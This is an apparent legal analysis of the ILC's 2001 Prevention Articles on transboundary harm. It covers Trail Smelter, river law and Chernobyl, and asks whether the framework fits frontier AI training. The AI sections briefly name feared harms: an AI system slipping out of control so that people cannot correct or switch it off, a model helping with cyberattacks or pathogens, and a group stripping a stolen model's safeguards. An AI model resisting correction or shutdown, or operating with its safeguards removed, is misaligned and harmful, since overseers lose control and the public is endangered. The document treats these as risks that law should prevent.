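# The ILC Prevention Articles and AI risk shared by all states: does a framework built for a source state and its neighbours still work?

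## What do the Prevention Articles require of states?

The Prevention Articles are 19 draft rules on what a state must do when an activity on its territory could cause significant harm in another state. They apply to activities such as chemical works, dams and nuclear plants, which are lawful and usually valuable to the host state but could cause harm across a border. The International Law Commission (ILC), a body of 34 legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly to codify and develop international law, adopted the articles in 2001. The final text, *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), includes the ILC's official explanation of each article.

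The ILC took up the wider subject in 1978 as international liability for the harmful consequences of lawful acts. Its members disagreed for years about who should pay for such harm, and in 1992 they separated prevention from compensation so that work on prevention could move ahead. Pemmaraju (2023), the ILC member who led the drafting from 1997, recounts this history in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. The Prevention Articles deal with the phase before harm occurs, while compensation went into a separate set of principles, which the ILC finished in 2006.

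The Prevention Articles are not a treaty. The ILC recommended that the General Assembly consider making one, but the Assembly took note of the text and has since returned to it every three years without deciding whether to do so. According to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 74th session*, some governments in the 2019 debate wanted to keep the Articles as non-binding guidance or regarded them as law already, while others saw a use for a convention. The UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022) shows that the Assembly's legal committee recommended that year that the Articles be commended to governments once more, "without prejudice to any future action". The Assembly is due to take up the subject again in the session that opens in 2027.

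Much of the Articles' content nevertheless binds states as customary law, which is unwritten law formed by what states do in the belief that they are legally obliged to do it. Pemmaraju counts due diligence, prior authorization and the duty to notify and consult among the parts that courts have confirmed. The scope of this custom is less settled. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has taken the view that states have a legal duty to prevent global transboundary harm, but the United States rejected that view as "unfounded" in May 2026, according to JURIST's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution confirming state obligations to combat climate change* (2026).

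### The Trail Smelter case

Lawyers usually trace the duty of prevention to a dispute over a zinc and lead smelter at Trail, British Columbia, about seven miles from the US border. Sulphur dioxide from the smelter drifted down the Columbia River valley and caused damage in Washington State. Under a 1935 convention, Canada paid $350,000 for the damage done before 1932, and the two governments left the remaining questions to a three-member tribunal.

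The arbitrators were well placed to establish the facts. The United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (1941) records that they inspected the smelter and the valley, held hearings in three cities and had readings from automatic sulphur dioxide recorders on both sides of the border. But in 1938 they judged the data inadequate for a permanent decision and obtained an extension of more than two years. In 1941 they held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, provided that the case is of serious consequence and clear and convincing evidence establishes the injury. They found Canada responsible in international law for the conduct of the privately owned smelter and required the smelter to stop causing damage.

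The Trail Smelter dispute was small. Northport, an American town in the path of the smelter's fumes, had 391 inhabitants in 1930, and the evidence covered land up to about forty miles south of the border. Canada had also accepted international responsibility for the damage in the 1935 convention, so the arbitrators never faced a government that denied responsibility for the smelter. They ruled after the fumes had caused damage, whereas the state's duties under the Articles begin while a project like the smelter is still being planned.

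### A chemical plant near a border

Suppose a company wants to build a pesticide plant in state A, ten kilometres upstream and upwind of state B. A is the state of origin, the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, someone plans or carries out the activity. B is the affected state, short for the Articles' "State likely to be affected". B qualifies because it faces the risk, even if no harm has occurred.

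The Articles cover the plant only if it passes the four tests in Article 1. International law must not prohibit the plant; it must be in A's territory or otherwise under A's jurisdiction or control; it must involve a risk of significant transboundary harm; and that harm must come from the plant's physical consequences, here gas or effluent. The International Law Commission (ILC) included the first test partly so that B could demand precautions without having to show that the plant was unlawful. If A neglects its duties, A may incur responsibility for the neglect, but the plant does not become illegal. The ILC decided against attaching a list of hazardous activities because new technology would soon outdate it and because the risk of most activities depends on where and how someone runs them.

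Article 2 sets the threshold. The ILC defines risk as the combined effect of an accident's probability and the damage it would do, so two quite different plants can qualify. One leaks solvent into the river in most years, which is a high probability of significant harm. The other almost never leaks, but it stores a gas that could kill the population of a town in B, which is a low probability of disastrous harm. A plant with a very low probability of causing merely significant harm does not qualify.

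Under paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 2, "significant" harm is more than "detectable" but need not be "serious" or "substantial". A faint smell in a border village would only be detectable, while contaminated wells or a ruined harvest would be significant because they do real, objectively measurable harm to health, property or agriculture. The ILC conceded that the word is ambiguous and involves a value judgement that can change with time. According to the United Nations summary, some governments were still complaining in 2019 that the Articles do not define significant transboundary harm. The ILC was even less specific about probability, and put no figure on how improbable a disaster must be before a state may ignore it. The source state and the affected state need not share a border, but harm to the global commons, areas such as the high seas that belong to no state, does not count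 by itself.

Whether there is a risk is an objective question. It depends on what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so A cannot excuse itself by pointing out that the company underrated the danger. The answer can change after the plant opens. The International Law Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and adds that new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure previously thought sound.

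Under Article 3, the central duty, A must "take all appropriate measures" to prevent the plant from doing significant harm in B or, where it cannot rule such harm out, to minimise the risk. This is a duty of due diligence, so it governs A's conduct and does not require A to guarantee a result. If the plant explodes even though A made every effort expected of a good government, A has not broken Article 3. The effort expected depends on the hazard, so A would need stricter rules and more vigorous enforcement for the plant with the lethal gas than for the one with the leaking solvent. It also depends on A's wealth, though poverty never releases a state from the duty altogether. The ICJ took a similar view of environmental harm in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them", in the passage that the University of Auckland quotes. A commentary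 on the Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, highlights the Court's finding that the standard rises with both the probability and the seriousness of the harm.

An arbitration of 1872 suggests that A could not defend itself by saying that it treats the plant exactly as its own law requires. The United States had brought a claim against Britain over the *Alabama*, a warship built in a British yard for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns", while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to what was at stake. The tribunal seems to have preferred the American version, and it criticised the British case for overlooking a state's obligation to amend laws that are too weak. The International Law Commission relies on that exchange and on a case much closer to the pesticide plant. In 1986,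 after chemicals from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed in due diligence by not regulating the industry adequately. If a private company runs the plant, A must set up a suitable regulatory framework and apply it, but does not have to supervise the plant's daily work.

Scientific doubt does not suspend the duty either. Pemmaraju points to a 2011 opinion in which the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea made precaution part of due diligence. A state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible indications of a risk, even when the evidence is insufficient. The duty is limited to foreseeable consequences, meaning those an informed observer could have anticipated, but a state must keep looking for activities on its territory that carry a risk.

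Article 4 obliges A and B to cooperate in good faith and, where necessary, to seek help from a competent international organization. The ILC required cooperation because B may know better than anyone which part of its territory is most vulnerable. Other states may help, but they have no duty to.

Under Article 6, A must require the company to get its authorization before starting the plant, and again before making any major change to it, such as adding production capacity or using a new technology on a large scale. Plants that were already running when A took on these obligations also need authorization, after a suitable adjustment period. If the company breaks the terms, A must act, and must withdraw the authorization if necessary.

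Article 7 requires A to base its permit decision on an assessment of the harm the plant could do in B. The company will normally carry out the assessment within A's guidelines, but A should designate an authority to evaluate it and should accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. The International Law Commission left the contents of the assessment largely to national law, requiring only that it evaluate the possible effects across the border on people, property and the environment.

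Every later step in the procedure depends on what this assessment finds. In 2015 the ICJ held that Costa Rica had broken its obligations by building a road along the San Juan River without an environmental impact assessment. It also held that Nicaragua, which was dredging the same river, did not have to carry out one or to notify and consult Costa Rica, because the dredging posed no risk of significant transboundary harm. Pemmaraju cites both rulings as applications of the same principles. The state of origin makes the first finding, and if it honestly finds no significant risk, it does not have to notify its neighbour.

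If A's assessment does show such a risk, Article 8 requires A to notify B in good time and send it the technical information, including both the raw data and the analysis behind A's conclusions. B then has up to six months to respond, and A may not decide on the permit until B responds or the six months run out. If A later discovers that the plant also threatens state C, it must notify C as soon as it has had a reasonable time to confirm this.

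A state that skips this step may face few legal consequences. Uruguay authorized pulp mills on a river it shares with Argentina without first informing Argentina, and in 2010 the ICJ ruled that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations. But the Court found no breach of Uruguay's substantive obligations and held that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy. The obligations came from a 1975 treaty between the two countries, so Argentina had a stronger legal case than a state that could invoke only the Articles.

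B may object to the plant, or may want a different storage tank or a higher chimney. If either state asks, Article 9 obliges both to consult, within a time frame agreed at the start, and to look for measures both can accept. They must seek an equitable balance of interests by weighing the risks, benefits and costs that Article 10 lists. B has no veto, so if the talks fail, A may still authorize the plant, but it must take B's interests into account.

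Now suppose that A's officials see no significant risk and never write to B, whose government learns of the plant from the newspapers. Article 11 allows B to ask A to apply Article 8 after all. B must have reasonable grounds and document them, because the International Law Commission wanted "more than a vague and unsubstantiated apprehension" behind such a request. This is awkward for B, since A has not yet shown it any data. A must then reconsider. If it reaches the same conclusion, it must send B its reasons in writing, and if those do not satisfy B, the two states must promptly begin consultations. During the consultations, A must, if B asks, arrange feasible measures to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period.

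Once the plant is running, Article 12 requires both states to exchange information relevant to prevention, and to continue doing so after the plant closes if it leaves dangerous residues behind. The states must also inform the people at risk and find out their views (Article 13), and A must give residents of B access to its courts on the same terms as its own residents (Article 15). A must prepare contingency plans and, in an emergency, warn B without delay (Articles 16 and 17).

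Article 14 permits A to withhold information from B if it is vital to A's national security, is an industrial secret, or is protected by intellectual property law. A must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of harm B may face. The ILC called the exception narrow, but its scope in practice depends a good deal on A, because Article 14 has no mechanism of its own for checking whether a document is vital.

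Article 19 lets A and B settle a dispute by any peaceful means they agree on, from negotiation to a court. If they cannot agree on one within six months, either may insist on a fact-finding commission. Each state nominates one member, and those two choose a chairperson of another nationality. If they have not done so within three months, either state may ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint the chairperson. If one state refuses to nominate a member, the Secretary-General can appoint a one-person commission at the other's request, so a state cannot block the inquiry by staying away. The commission reports findings and recommendations, which A and B must consider in good faith but need not follow. According to Pemmaraju, many ILC members opposed compulsory settlement of disputes, but they could agree on compulsory fact-finding because such disputes were bound to centre on facts about the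 risk.

### Frontier AI as a hazardous activity

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the training runs that produce them. In a training run, a developer passes huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simulated neurons and adjusts the network's numerical settings, called weights, until it performs well. This uses a very large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers don't program the model's abilities directly, so they discover much of what it can do by testing it. The finished weights are a computer file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

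The gravest fears about AI concern three kinds of harm. Developers might lose control of a system that pursues unintended aims and that people can no longer correct or switch off. A model might carry out, or help people carry out, cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks on a scale that few attackers could manage today. Or it might give a small group the expertise to make and release a dangerous pathogen. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, covers the same dangers and proposes that governments report critical AI incidents within about 72 hours. These incidents include autonomous cyberattacks, the failure of biological safeguards, a significant loss of control and the theft of model weights. The proposal has a similar purpose to the emergency warning in Article 17.

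These harms can spread much further than a chemical leak. A cloud of gas thins out with distance, but a contagious pathogen spreads wherever people travel, and hostile software copies itself across networks regardless of where its makers live. Here, a shared risk is one whose harm would fall on all or most states, whichever state it starts in. If the pesticide plant were a training run instead, A would have to license the run, assess what the model might do abroad, notify practically every government in the world and wait up to six months for their replies.

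Prevention also matters more when the harm could be this large. The International Law Commission preferred prevention to compensation because money often cannot restore what an accident destroys, and after a global catastrophe there might be nobody able to pay. Even for lesser harms, the law of compensation is underdeveloped. Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that scholars of responsible AI have done far more work on identifying and preventing harm than on who is liable once AI has caused it, particularly when the harm crosses borders.

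The rest of this analysis assumes that training a frontier model counts as a hazardous activity under the Articles. Lawyers can dispute that, chiefly because Article 1 covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". The International Law Commission (ILC) chose those words to exclude the effects of monetary, socio-economic and similar policies, which are very different from an AI system disabling a power grid. But the ILC set a stricter test in paragraph 17 of its commentary to Article 1, where it wrote that the activities "must themselves have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality". It gave the example of a weapons stockpile, where an accidental explosion is a consequence of storing the weapons because the materials are explosive, but the use of the weapons in a war is not.

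On that reasoning, a terrorist who uses a model to design a pathogen resembles the army that fires the weapons, because another human decision comes between the training run and the deaths. Loss of control is closer to the explosion at the depot, because the danger would lie in the model itself. A sceptic could still object that the model is dangerous because of information, while the power a data centre draws and the heat it gives off would not injure anyone abroad.

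Writers on cyberattacks faced this obstacle earlier. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Transboundary harm* notes that some jurists would extend liability for transboundary harm to cyberspace, but it also quotes the ILC's requirement of physical consequences. Pemmaraju, who knew what the drafters meant, is open to applying at least some of the duties to cyberattacks. He also wrote that risks unrelated to physical consequences, which nobody can trace to a source, need to be treated on a different basis. Frontier AI falls somewhere between these two cases. Its worst harms would ultimately be physical, and investigators could in principle trace a model to the developer that trained it. The ILC refused to draw up a list because technology would overtake it, which also supports a broad reading. Paragraph 17 supports a narrow one, and a court could reasonably adopt either.

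Experts' wide disagreement about the probability of an AI catastrophe is a smaller obstacle to treating it as a "risk" under the Articles. Article 2 expressly includes a low probability of disaster, and if precaution is part of due diligence, plausible indications of risk are enough to require a government to act.

A government that successfully argued that Article 1 does not cover its AI activities would still have other duties. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives an obligation to regulate AI from the human right to life, which requires states to protect people from foreseeable threats. The European Court of Human Rights has applied this duty to a natural disaster, so the threat need not come from a human being. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has also accepted that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad when the activity that causes it originates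 in the state's territory. This obligation does not depend on the meaning of "physical consequences" in Article 1. However, it includes nothing like the notification and six-month wait in Article 8, through which other governments would learn of a dangerous training run before it began.

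## How far do the Articles assume one source and a few affected states?

State A had to write to only one government about its pesticide plant, but for a training run whose risk all states share, it would have to write to the other 192 members of the United Nations. If the Articles are read as rules for two neighbours, applying them to the training run would go well beyond their purpose. They could also be read as rules for any number of states. Parts of the text support each reading, and the answer differs across three patterns of risk.

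Trail was a one-to-one case, in which one state hosted the smelter and one other state suffered from it. A nuclear reactor explosion is a one-to-many case, because fallout from one country can land in dozens of others. In a many-to-many case, several states host the same kind of activity and each faces danger from the rest. Frontier AI would be one-to-many if a single country trained all the models. It is closer to many-to-many because companies in more than one country train advanced models, although most states would still only be victims.

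### The wording of the Articles

The case for a bilateral reading rests mainly on the commentaries. In paragraph 9 of its commentary to Article 2, the International Law Commission (ILC) admitted that it could not forecast every form of transboundary harm, but it wanted to "draw a line and clearly distinguish" the state that conducts an activity from the state that suffers. States that are neither source nor victim have no duty to help, according to paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 4. In paragraph 4 of the commentary to Article 12, the ILC explained that governments would exchange information directly because hazardous activities were "most likely to involve a few States". The articles themselves add one phrase in Article 11, which has "the two States" consult when a state that received no notification is dissatisfied with the source state's reasons.

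The definitions are wider than this. Article 2 defines the affected state as "the State or States" that face the risk, and they need not border the state of origin. The ILC added that an activity may have more than one affected state, and that several states might make a request under Article 11 about the same activity. In explaining the phrase "the two States", it described consultations with "the other State (or States)". Article 9 lets "any of them" ask for consultations, where a drafter thinking only of a pair would probably have written "either". The duty under Article 8 to notify states identified late, like state C in the pesticide example, only makes sense if the list of affected states can grow.

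The "clear line" that the commentary to Article 2 draws between source and affected states is also as easy to apply with fifty affected states as with one. A catastrophe that began with an American model would kill Americans too, but harm inside the state of origin does not count as transboundary, so the United States would still be the source and every other state would be an affected state.

The commentary to Article 4 exempts bystanders from the duty to cooperate, but the exemption has no effect when every state is either a source of the risk or a potential victim. Every state is then a "State concerned", and Article 4 obliges all of them to cooperate in good faith, even though the exemption looks like evidence that the Articles assume a small group of states.

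The drafting history gives the wide reading less support than it first appears to. In a draft of the commentaries dated 1 June, the International Law Commission (2001) extended the Article 5 duty to pass laws and set up monitoring to states that could foresee that they "might become States concerned". The final commentary replaces that sentence with a remark that states may appropriately take such action in advance, for example by setting up monitoring before they approve an activity. The change matters little to a state that already faces a risk from AI, which Article 2 covers anyway, but more to a state that expects its first frontier developer, because the June draft would have made its duty to prepare explicit.

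The same draft quoted a British case of 1932 in which Lord Atkin defined a neighbour in law as anyone so closely and directly affected by an act that the person acting ought reasonably to have them in mind. That test depends on what a person can foresee and sets no limit on the number of neighbours. The ILC also dropped this quotation, but the final text reaches a similar result because it defines an affected state by its exposure to risk, whether or not it shares a border with the source state.

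The better reading is that the Articles legally cover risks that one state poses to many, but leave the practical arrangements to others. The ILC's remark about "a few States" was a prediction about the usual case. In the next sentence, it considered information that might affect a large number of states and suggested that governments could exchange it through competent international organizations. But it did not create such an organization or oblige an existing one to handle the exchange. According to the commentary to Article 4, international organizations can help only as far as their own constitutions allow.

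### The debt to river law

Much of the Articles' procedure came from the law on shared rivers, which helps explain why it so often sounds bilateral. The ILC finished draft articles on international watercourses in 1994, and Pemmaraju recalls that its 1996 draft on hazardous activities followed their approach. Governments turned the watercourses draft into a treaty in 1997, the Watercourses Convention, whose text appears in the Centre for International Law's *1997 Convention on the Law of the Non-Navigational Uses of International Watercourses* (1997). The ILC's commentaries to the Prevention Articles repeatedly cite that treaty as a model or a parallel.

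| Prevention Articles | Subject | Watercourses Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2 | Threshold of "significant" harm | Article 7 |
| Article 10 | Factors in the balance of interests | Article 6 |
| Article 11 | Procedure when no notification has arrived | Article 18 |
| Article 13 | Information to the public | Article 12 |
| Article 14 | Information vital to national security | Article 31 |
| Article 15 | Equal access to courts | Article 32 |
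| Article 16 | Contingency plans | Article 28(4) |
| Article 17 | Warning of an emergency | Article 28(2) |
| Article 19 | Fact-finding commission | Article 33 |

The phrase "the two States" also appears in Article 18 of the river treaty, so the ILC seems to have carried it over with the rest of the procedure. Compulsory fact-finding also comes from the river treaty. A United Nations record of the General Assembly's 1996 debate on the draft treaty describes a similar compromise, in which fact-finding was compulsory if negotiations failed but mediation and conciliation remained optional.

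The states that share a river basin are few and unusually easy to identify. The Danube basin, which has more countries than any other, includes 19. Within that group, the Watercourses Convention is not especially bilateral. Every one of these states may take part in negotiating an agreement that covers the whole river. All of them must regularly exchange data on the condition of the water, even when no state is planning a dam, and they may set up joint commissions to manage their cooperation.

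The ILC borrowed the procedures for a particular project but left out most of these arrangements for the group. Under Article 12 of the Prevention Articles, states exchange information "concerning that activity", and the commentary stresses that this duty does not cover information in general. Joint commissions appear only in the commentary, as a good way to prepare for emergencies. The ILC presumably left out the group arrangements because the neighbours of a chemical plant, unlike the states on a river, may share only their exposure to the plant.

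The ILC also changed the roles of the states, turning the river treaty's many-to-many model into one with a source on one side and victims on the other. Under Article 6 of the river treaty, states weigh the social and economic needs of all the watercourse states concerned, each of which may both use the water and be harmed by the others' use. Under Article 10 of the Prevention Articles, they weigh the advantages of an activity to the state of origin against the potential harm to the affected state. The river treaty's model would have fit AI better, since the governments with the most advanced AI developers also have reason to fear each other's developers.

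The Prevention Articles give a notified state up to six months to reply. They omit the further six months that the Watercourses Convention allows a state that has special difficulty evaluating the project. This is a smaller omission, but it could matter for a risk that reaches every country. Many governments employ few people, if any, who could evaluate a safety assessment of a frontier model, and those governments are the most likely to need the extra time.

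### Chernobyl and early notification

The best-known accident to spread from one state to many happened while the ILC was still working on the subject. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and the wind carried radioactive material over much of Europe. The Soviet government announced the accident only on the evening of 28 April, after workers at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, had detected the fallout. Sweden had no land border with the Soviet Union, and nobody could have predicted before the explosion exactly which countries the fallout would reach.

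Governments responded quickly. Five months after the explosion, the member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). It needed the consent of only three states to take effect. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day it opened for signature, and it entered into force a month later, on 27 October 1986. According to Pemmaraju, a second convention, on mutual assistance, followed the accident.

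The Early Notification Convention applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that could affect safety in another state. The state where the accident happens must immediately notify the states that "are or may be physically affected", either directly or through the IAEA. It must also supply the available data on the time and place of the accident, its likely cause, the quantity and composition of the release, the weather and the state's protective measures. The IAEA then passes the notification on to every party to the treaty, every IAEA member and any other state that may be affected. Each party designates a contact point available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps an up-to-date list of these contacts.

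Under this arrangement, the source state can give one warning to the IAEA in the first hours without knowing which states the fallout will reach. The IAEA must also warn endangered states that have not joined the treaty. Membership took a long time to spread. Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database, dates Albania's accession to 2003 and Bahrain's to 2011. A non-member has no duty under the treaty to warn anyone else. As a modest remedy, the drafters allowed a country without nuclear activities that borders a nuclear non-member to ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible.

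The treaty's main limitation as a model for prevention is that its duties begin only when an accident happens. It corresponds to Article 17 of the Prevention Articles, on emergencies, and the ILC cites it there. It has no equivalent of the assessment, notification and consultation that Articles 7 to 9 require beforehand. The later Convention on Nuclear Safety covers the period before an accident, but its preamble, as *Nuclear Safety* (2019) reproduces it, leaves responsibility with the state that has jurisdiction over the installation, even though it acknowledges that accidents may cross borders.

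Chernobyl did influence the law on warnings given before an accident. Pemmaraju links the accident and the two conventions to Principle 19 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, a non-binding statement on environment and development. Under Principle 19, states should notify "potentially affected States", in the plural, of activities that may cause significant environmental harm across borders, and consult them at an early stage. The ILC relied on this principle in its commentary to Article 8. The duty to notify therefore developed partly from an accident in one state that affected many others, as well as from disputes over rivers.

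A system of this type would be useful for AI but harder to rely on. The incident reports that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes would need similar contact points and a body to relay the reports. Radioactive fallout sets off detectors in other countries, as it did in Sweden, but the theft of a model's weights may leave no trace outside the company. Other governments would therefore depend much more on the company telling its own government, and on that government being honest with them.

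### The number of notifications and consultations

The UN has 193 members, so a state that authorizes one activity with a risk shared by all states must send 192 notifications and may receive 192 requests for consultations. Each additional state that authorizes such an activity must send another 192 notifications.

| Source states | Notifications, at one activity each | Pairs of states with a risk to discuss |
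|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 192 |
| 2 | 384 | 383 |
| 5 | 960 | 950 |
| 10 | 1,920 | 1,875 |
| 193 | 37,056 | 18,528 |

The last row is the extreme case, in which every UN member is both a source state and an affected state (193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 pairs). The rows for two to ten source states are more realistic for frontier AI in the near future, since most countries have no company able to train a frontier model. But the table assumes only one activity per state. Each new training run would need its own authorization, and a major change to an existing run could need one too. If five states each authorized four runs a year, they would owe 3,840 notifications annually (5 × 4 × 192).

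Sending these notifications would not be very difficult. The ILC let states choose how to inform one another, although it assumed they would normally use diplomatic channels. For a risk that is much the same everywhere, the source state could send one document to every embassy. The six-month waiting periods would run at the same time, so notifying 192 states need not delay a decision any longer than notifying one.

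Consultations would take far more work, because any affected state can demand them. The Articles do not state whether the source state may consult all the affected states in one meeting or must consult each separately. Article 9 does not rule out a single meeting, which would be the only practical option if even a quarter of the 192 affected states asked for consultations. But the source state would then have to hold something close to a UN conference for every training run, with little guidance from the Articles on how to organize it.

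An intermediary like the IAEA would considerably reduce the burden of communication. If every state reported to one organization, which then informed the rest, even the extreme case would require only 193 channels, compared with 18,528 for direct contact. An intermediary would help less with consultations, because it can forward a warning without anyone's agreement but cannot decide for its members how much risk they will accept.

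The fact-finding commission in Article 19 is the part of the Articles least suited to large numbers of states. The drafters did foresee disputes with several states on one side. Under paragraph 4, those states may agree on a common member of the commission, but if each nominates its own instead, the other side may nominate an equal number. Suppose all 192 other UN members were in dispute with one source state and each insisted on its own nominee. The source state could then nominate 192 as well, and with the chairperson the commission would have 385 members. The chairperson may not be a national of any party, so the nominees would have to choose someone without the nationality of any UN member, such as a citizen of the Vatican. If the affected states agreed on a common member, the commission would have only three members, but the same restriction on the chairperson would apply.

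### Several sources at once

The Articles provide for risks that one state's activity poses to one or more other states. They provide much less for risks that many states pose to many others. Article 2 allows for an affected "State or States", but it defines the state of origin as "the State" where the activity is planned or carried out. The commentary to Article 1 mentions several states with jurisdiction over the same activity, but that differs from several states each hosting an activity of its own.

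Lawyers could still apply the Articles to a risk that many states both create and face by taking one activity at a time. If A and B both train frontier models, A is the state of origin for its own run and an affected state for B's. Each notifies the other and can ask for consultations. The drafters seem to have expected that an affected state might host similar activities, because Article 10 requires the states to consider that state's standards for "the same or comparable activities". The Articles are also easier to apply to AI than to climate change, because investigators might be able to trace an AI disaster to one model.

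However, taking one activity at a time produces separate, unconnected procedures. Article 7 requires A to assess the possible harm from "that activity", so neither A nor B has to assess the combined risk of all the runs under way. The Articles also do not require A and B to consult each other about a shared limit, even when each would accept stricter rules only if the other did.

The same problem arises in disputes. Suppose that C, which has no AI developers, objects to the training runs in both A and B, while A and B object to each other's. Article 19 provides for two sides, but A would side with C against B while defending its own training runs against C. C would probably have to ask for two commissions. Article 19 has no procedure for combining them, so they could reach different conclusions about the dangers of very similar models.

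## Which state is the state of origin when an AI system crosses borders?

In the Trail Smelter arbitration, the smelter stood in Canada, so the tribunal did not have to decide which state the fumes came from. The source of an AI disaster could be harder to locate, because a company may have its headquarters in one country, rent a data centre in a second and serve customers in many others. This matters because the Articles put most of their duties on the state of origin. If two governments each expect the other to license a training run and notify other states, the affected states may not be told about it.

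### Territory, jurisdiction and control

In its commentary to Article 1, the International Law Commission (ILC) ranked territory above jurisdiction and control for identifying the state of origin. It treated territory as "conclusive evidence of jurisdiction" and wrote that the territorial state prevails when several states have competing jurisdiction over an activity. The ILC named territory separately because of doubts about how far international law lets a state regulate conduct abroad.

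A state must sometimes yield jurisdiction inside its own territory. For example, when a foreign ship exercises its right of innocent passage through coastal waters, the state whose flag it flies has the duties of prevention, not the coastal state.

"Jurisdiction" extends the duties to activities outside a state's territory that international law authorizes the state to regulate. The usual example is a ship on the high seas, which its flag state regulates. If a company trained a model aboard such a ship, the flag state would have to license the run and notify other governments. The ILC acknowledged that jurisdictional questions are complex and sometimes the core of a dispute, and it did not try to resolve them all.

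"Control" covers a state that holds power in fact without a legal right to it, such as an occupier. The ILC relied on the ICJ's 1971 opinion on Namibia, which South Africa kept governing after losing its legal title. The Court held that a state's liability for acts affecting other states rests on physical control of the territory, whether or not its title is valid. The ILC applied the same idea to brief interventions. A state that takes effective control of events under another's jurisdiction takes on the duties, but only if the other state can show that it was effectively ousted.

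When several states have concurrent jurisdiction over an activity, they must comply "individually and, when appropriate, jointly". This seems to conflict with the rule that the territorial state prevails over competing claims. The two rules are compatible if "competing" claims are those that cannot both be honoured, as when two governments give a company contradictory orders, and "concurrent" claims are those that can. The ILC's description of mixed jurisdictions as "not incompatible" supports that reading. However, its examples were all maritime, where a coastal state and a flag state may have authority over the same waters. It did not discuss the home state of a company that operates abroad, the case that matters most for AI.

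### One model in four countries

Suppose a company based in state A trains a model in a data centre in state B. Thieves copy the weights, or the company publishes them. A group in state C then removes the model's safeguards, and criminals run copies of the modified model on servers in state D. The copies disable hospital computers in dozens of countries.

| Step | State most likely to owe the duties | Main uncertainty |
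|---|---|---|
| Training | B, where the data centre stands | Whether A owes them as well, through its authority over the company |
| Release or theft | A for a release; the state that hosts the weights for a theft | Whether publishing or storing a file is a hazardous activity |
| Modification | C | How C could have known about the group |
| Running copies | D | Whether renting out ordinary servers needs a licence |

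B is the state of origin for the training run because the run takes place on its territory. B is therefore responsible for the licence, the assessment and the notifications. If A is only an affected state, B must also notify A of the dangers of a model that A's own engineers designed.

There are two arguments for also treating A as a state of origin. The first is that Article 2 refers to activities that are "planned or are carried out" under a state's jurisdiction, and the company planned the run in A. This argument is weak because the ILC seems to have included "planned" so that the duties would begin before an activity starts, not to make it matter where the planning happens. A better argument is that international law generally allows a state to regulate its own companies abroad, which would give A and B concurrent jurisdiction. But the same argument would make the home state of every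 multinational chemical company a state of origin for all its foreign plants, which the ILC probably did not intend when it made territory the dominant test.

B is nevertheless badly placed to judge the risk. The owner of the data centre knows how many chips the company is renting and how much power they draw, but the people who designed the model and tested it for dangerous abilities work in A. B could require their test results as a condition of the licence, but it may hesitate to press a tenant that could rent chips elsewhere. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, show how much a country's place in the AI supply chain can depend on whether one counts company headquarters or operations on its territory. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine of the positions they recorded, but operations on Swiss territory account for only one. For Vietnam the figures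 are one and four. They add that neither connection is enough to show that a government has control.

It would be most sensible for A to supervise the safety assessment and B to license the site, with one joint notification to all other states. The Articles do not require this division of work, although the word "jointly" permits it. If the company linked data centres in B and a neighbouring country for a single run, both hosts would be territorial states, so the rule that territory prevails could not be used to choose between them.

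If the company publishes the weights from its offices in A, A can regulate the release as an activity on its territory. If thieves copy the weights from the data centre, the question is whether B required adequate security. Theft is foreseeable, so the assessment before training and the terms of the licence should both have covered it. The company may well keep another copy in A, and A would then have to require adequate security there. A state that learns of the theft should treat it as an emergency under Article 17 and warn the other states without delay.

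If C's intelligence service had carried out the theft, B probably still could not use the test of control to escape its duties. B would have to show that C had effectively ousted it, and copying a file is very different from taking over the data centre.

Lawyers can dispute whether an exported model is still an "activity" of its maker's state. The law of compensation is similarly uncertain. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives people false health information, the local firm's liability is relatively clear, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

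C should require the group to obtain authorization because it is on C's territory. The group is unlikely to apply, and it may be hard to find, since modifying a finished model takes far less computing power than training one and may not require a large building that inspectors could visit. C's duty to look for hazardous activities covers only foreseeable ones. C's government could hardly claim ignorance if the company had published the weights with a description of what the model can do, but it would have a good excuse if A and B had kept the theft secret.

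D's position is even harder because a cloud company may rent out thousands of servers without knowing what its customers run on them, and a six-month notification procedure for each rental would be absurd. To meet its due diligence duty, D could more realistically require cloud companies to know their large customers and order them to shut down the copies as soon as a warning arrives. The criminals could move the copies to a fifth state within hours, and that state would then have the same duty. Even if the model spread without human instructions, the location of the servers would still identify a state, though there would be no operator to license.

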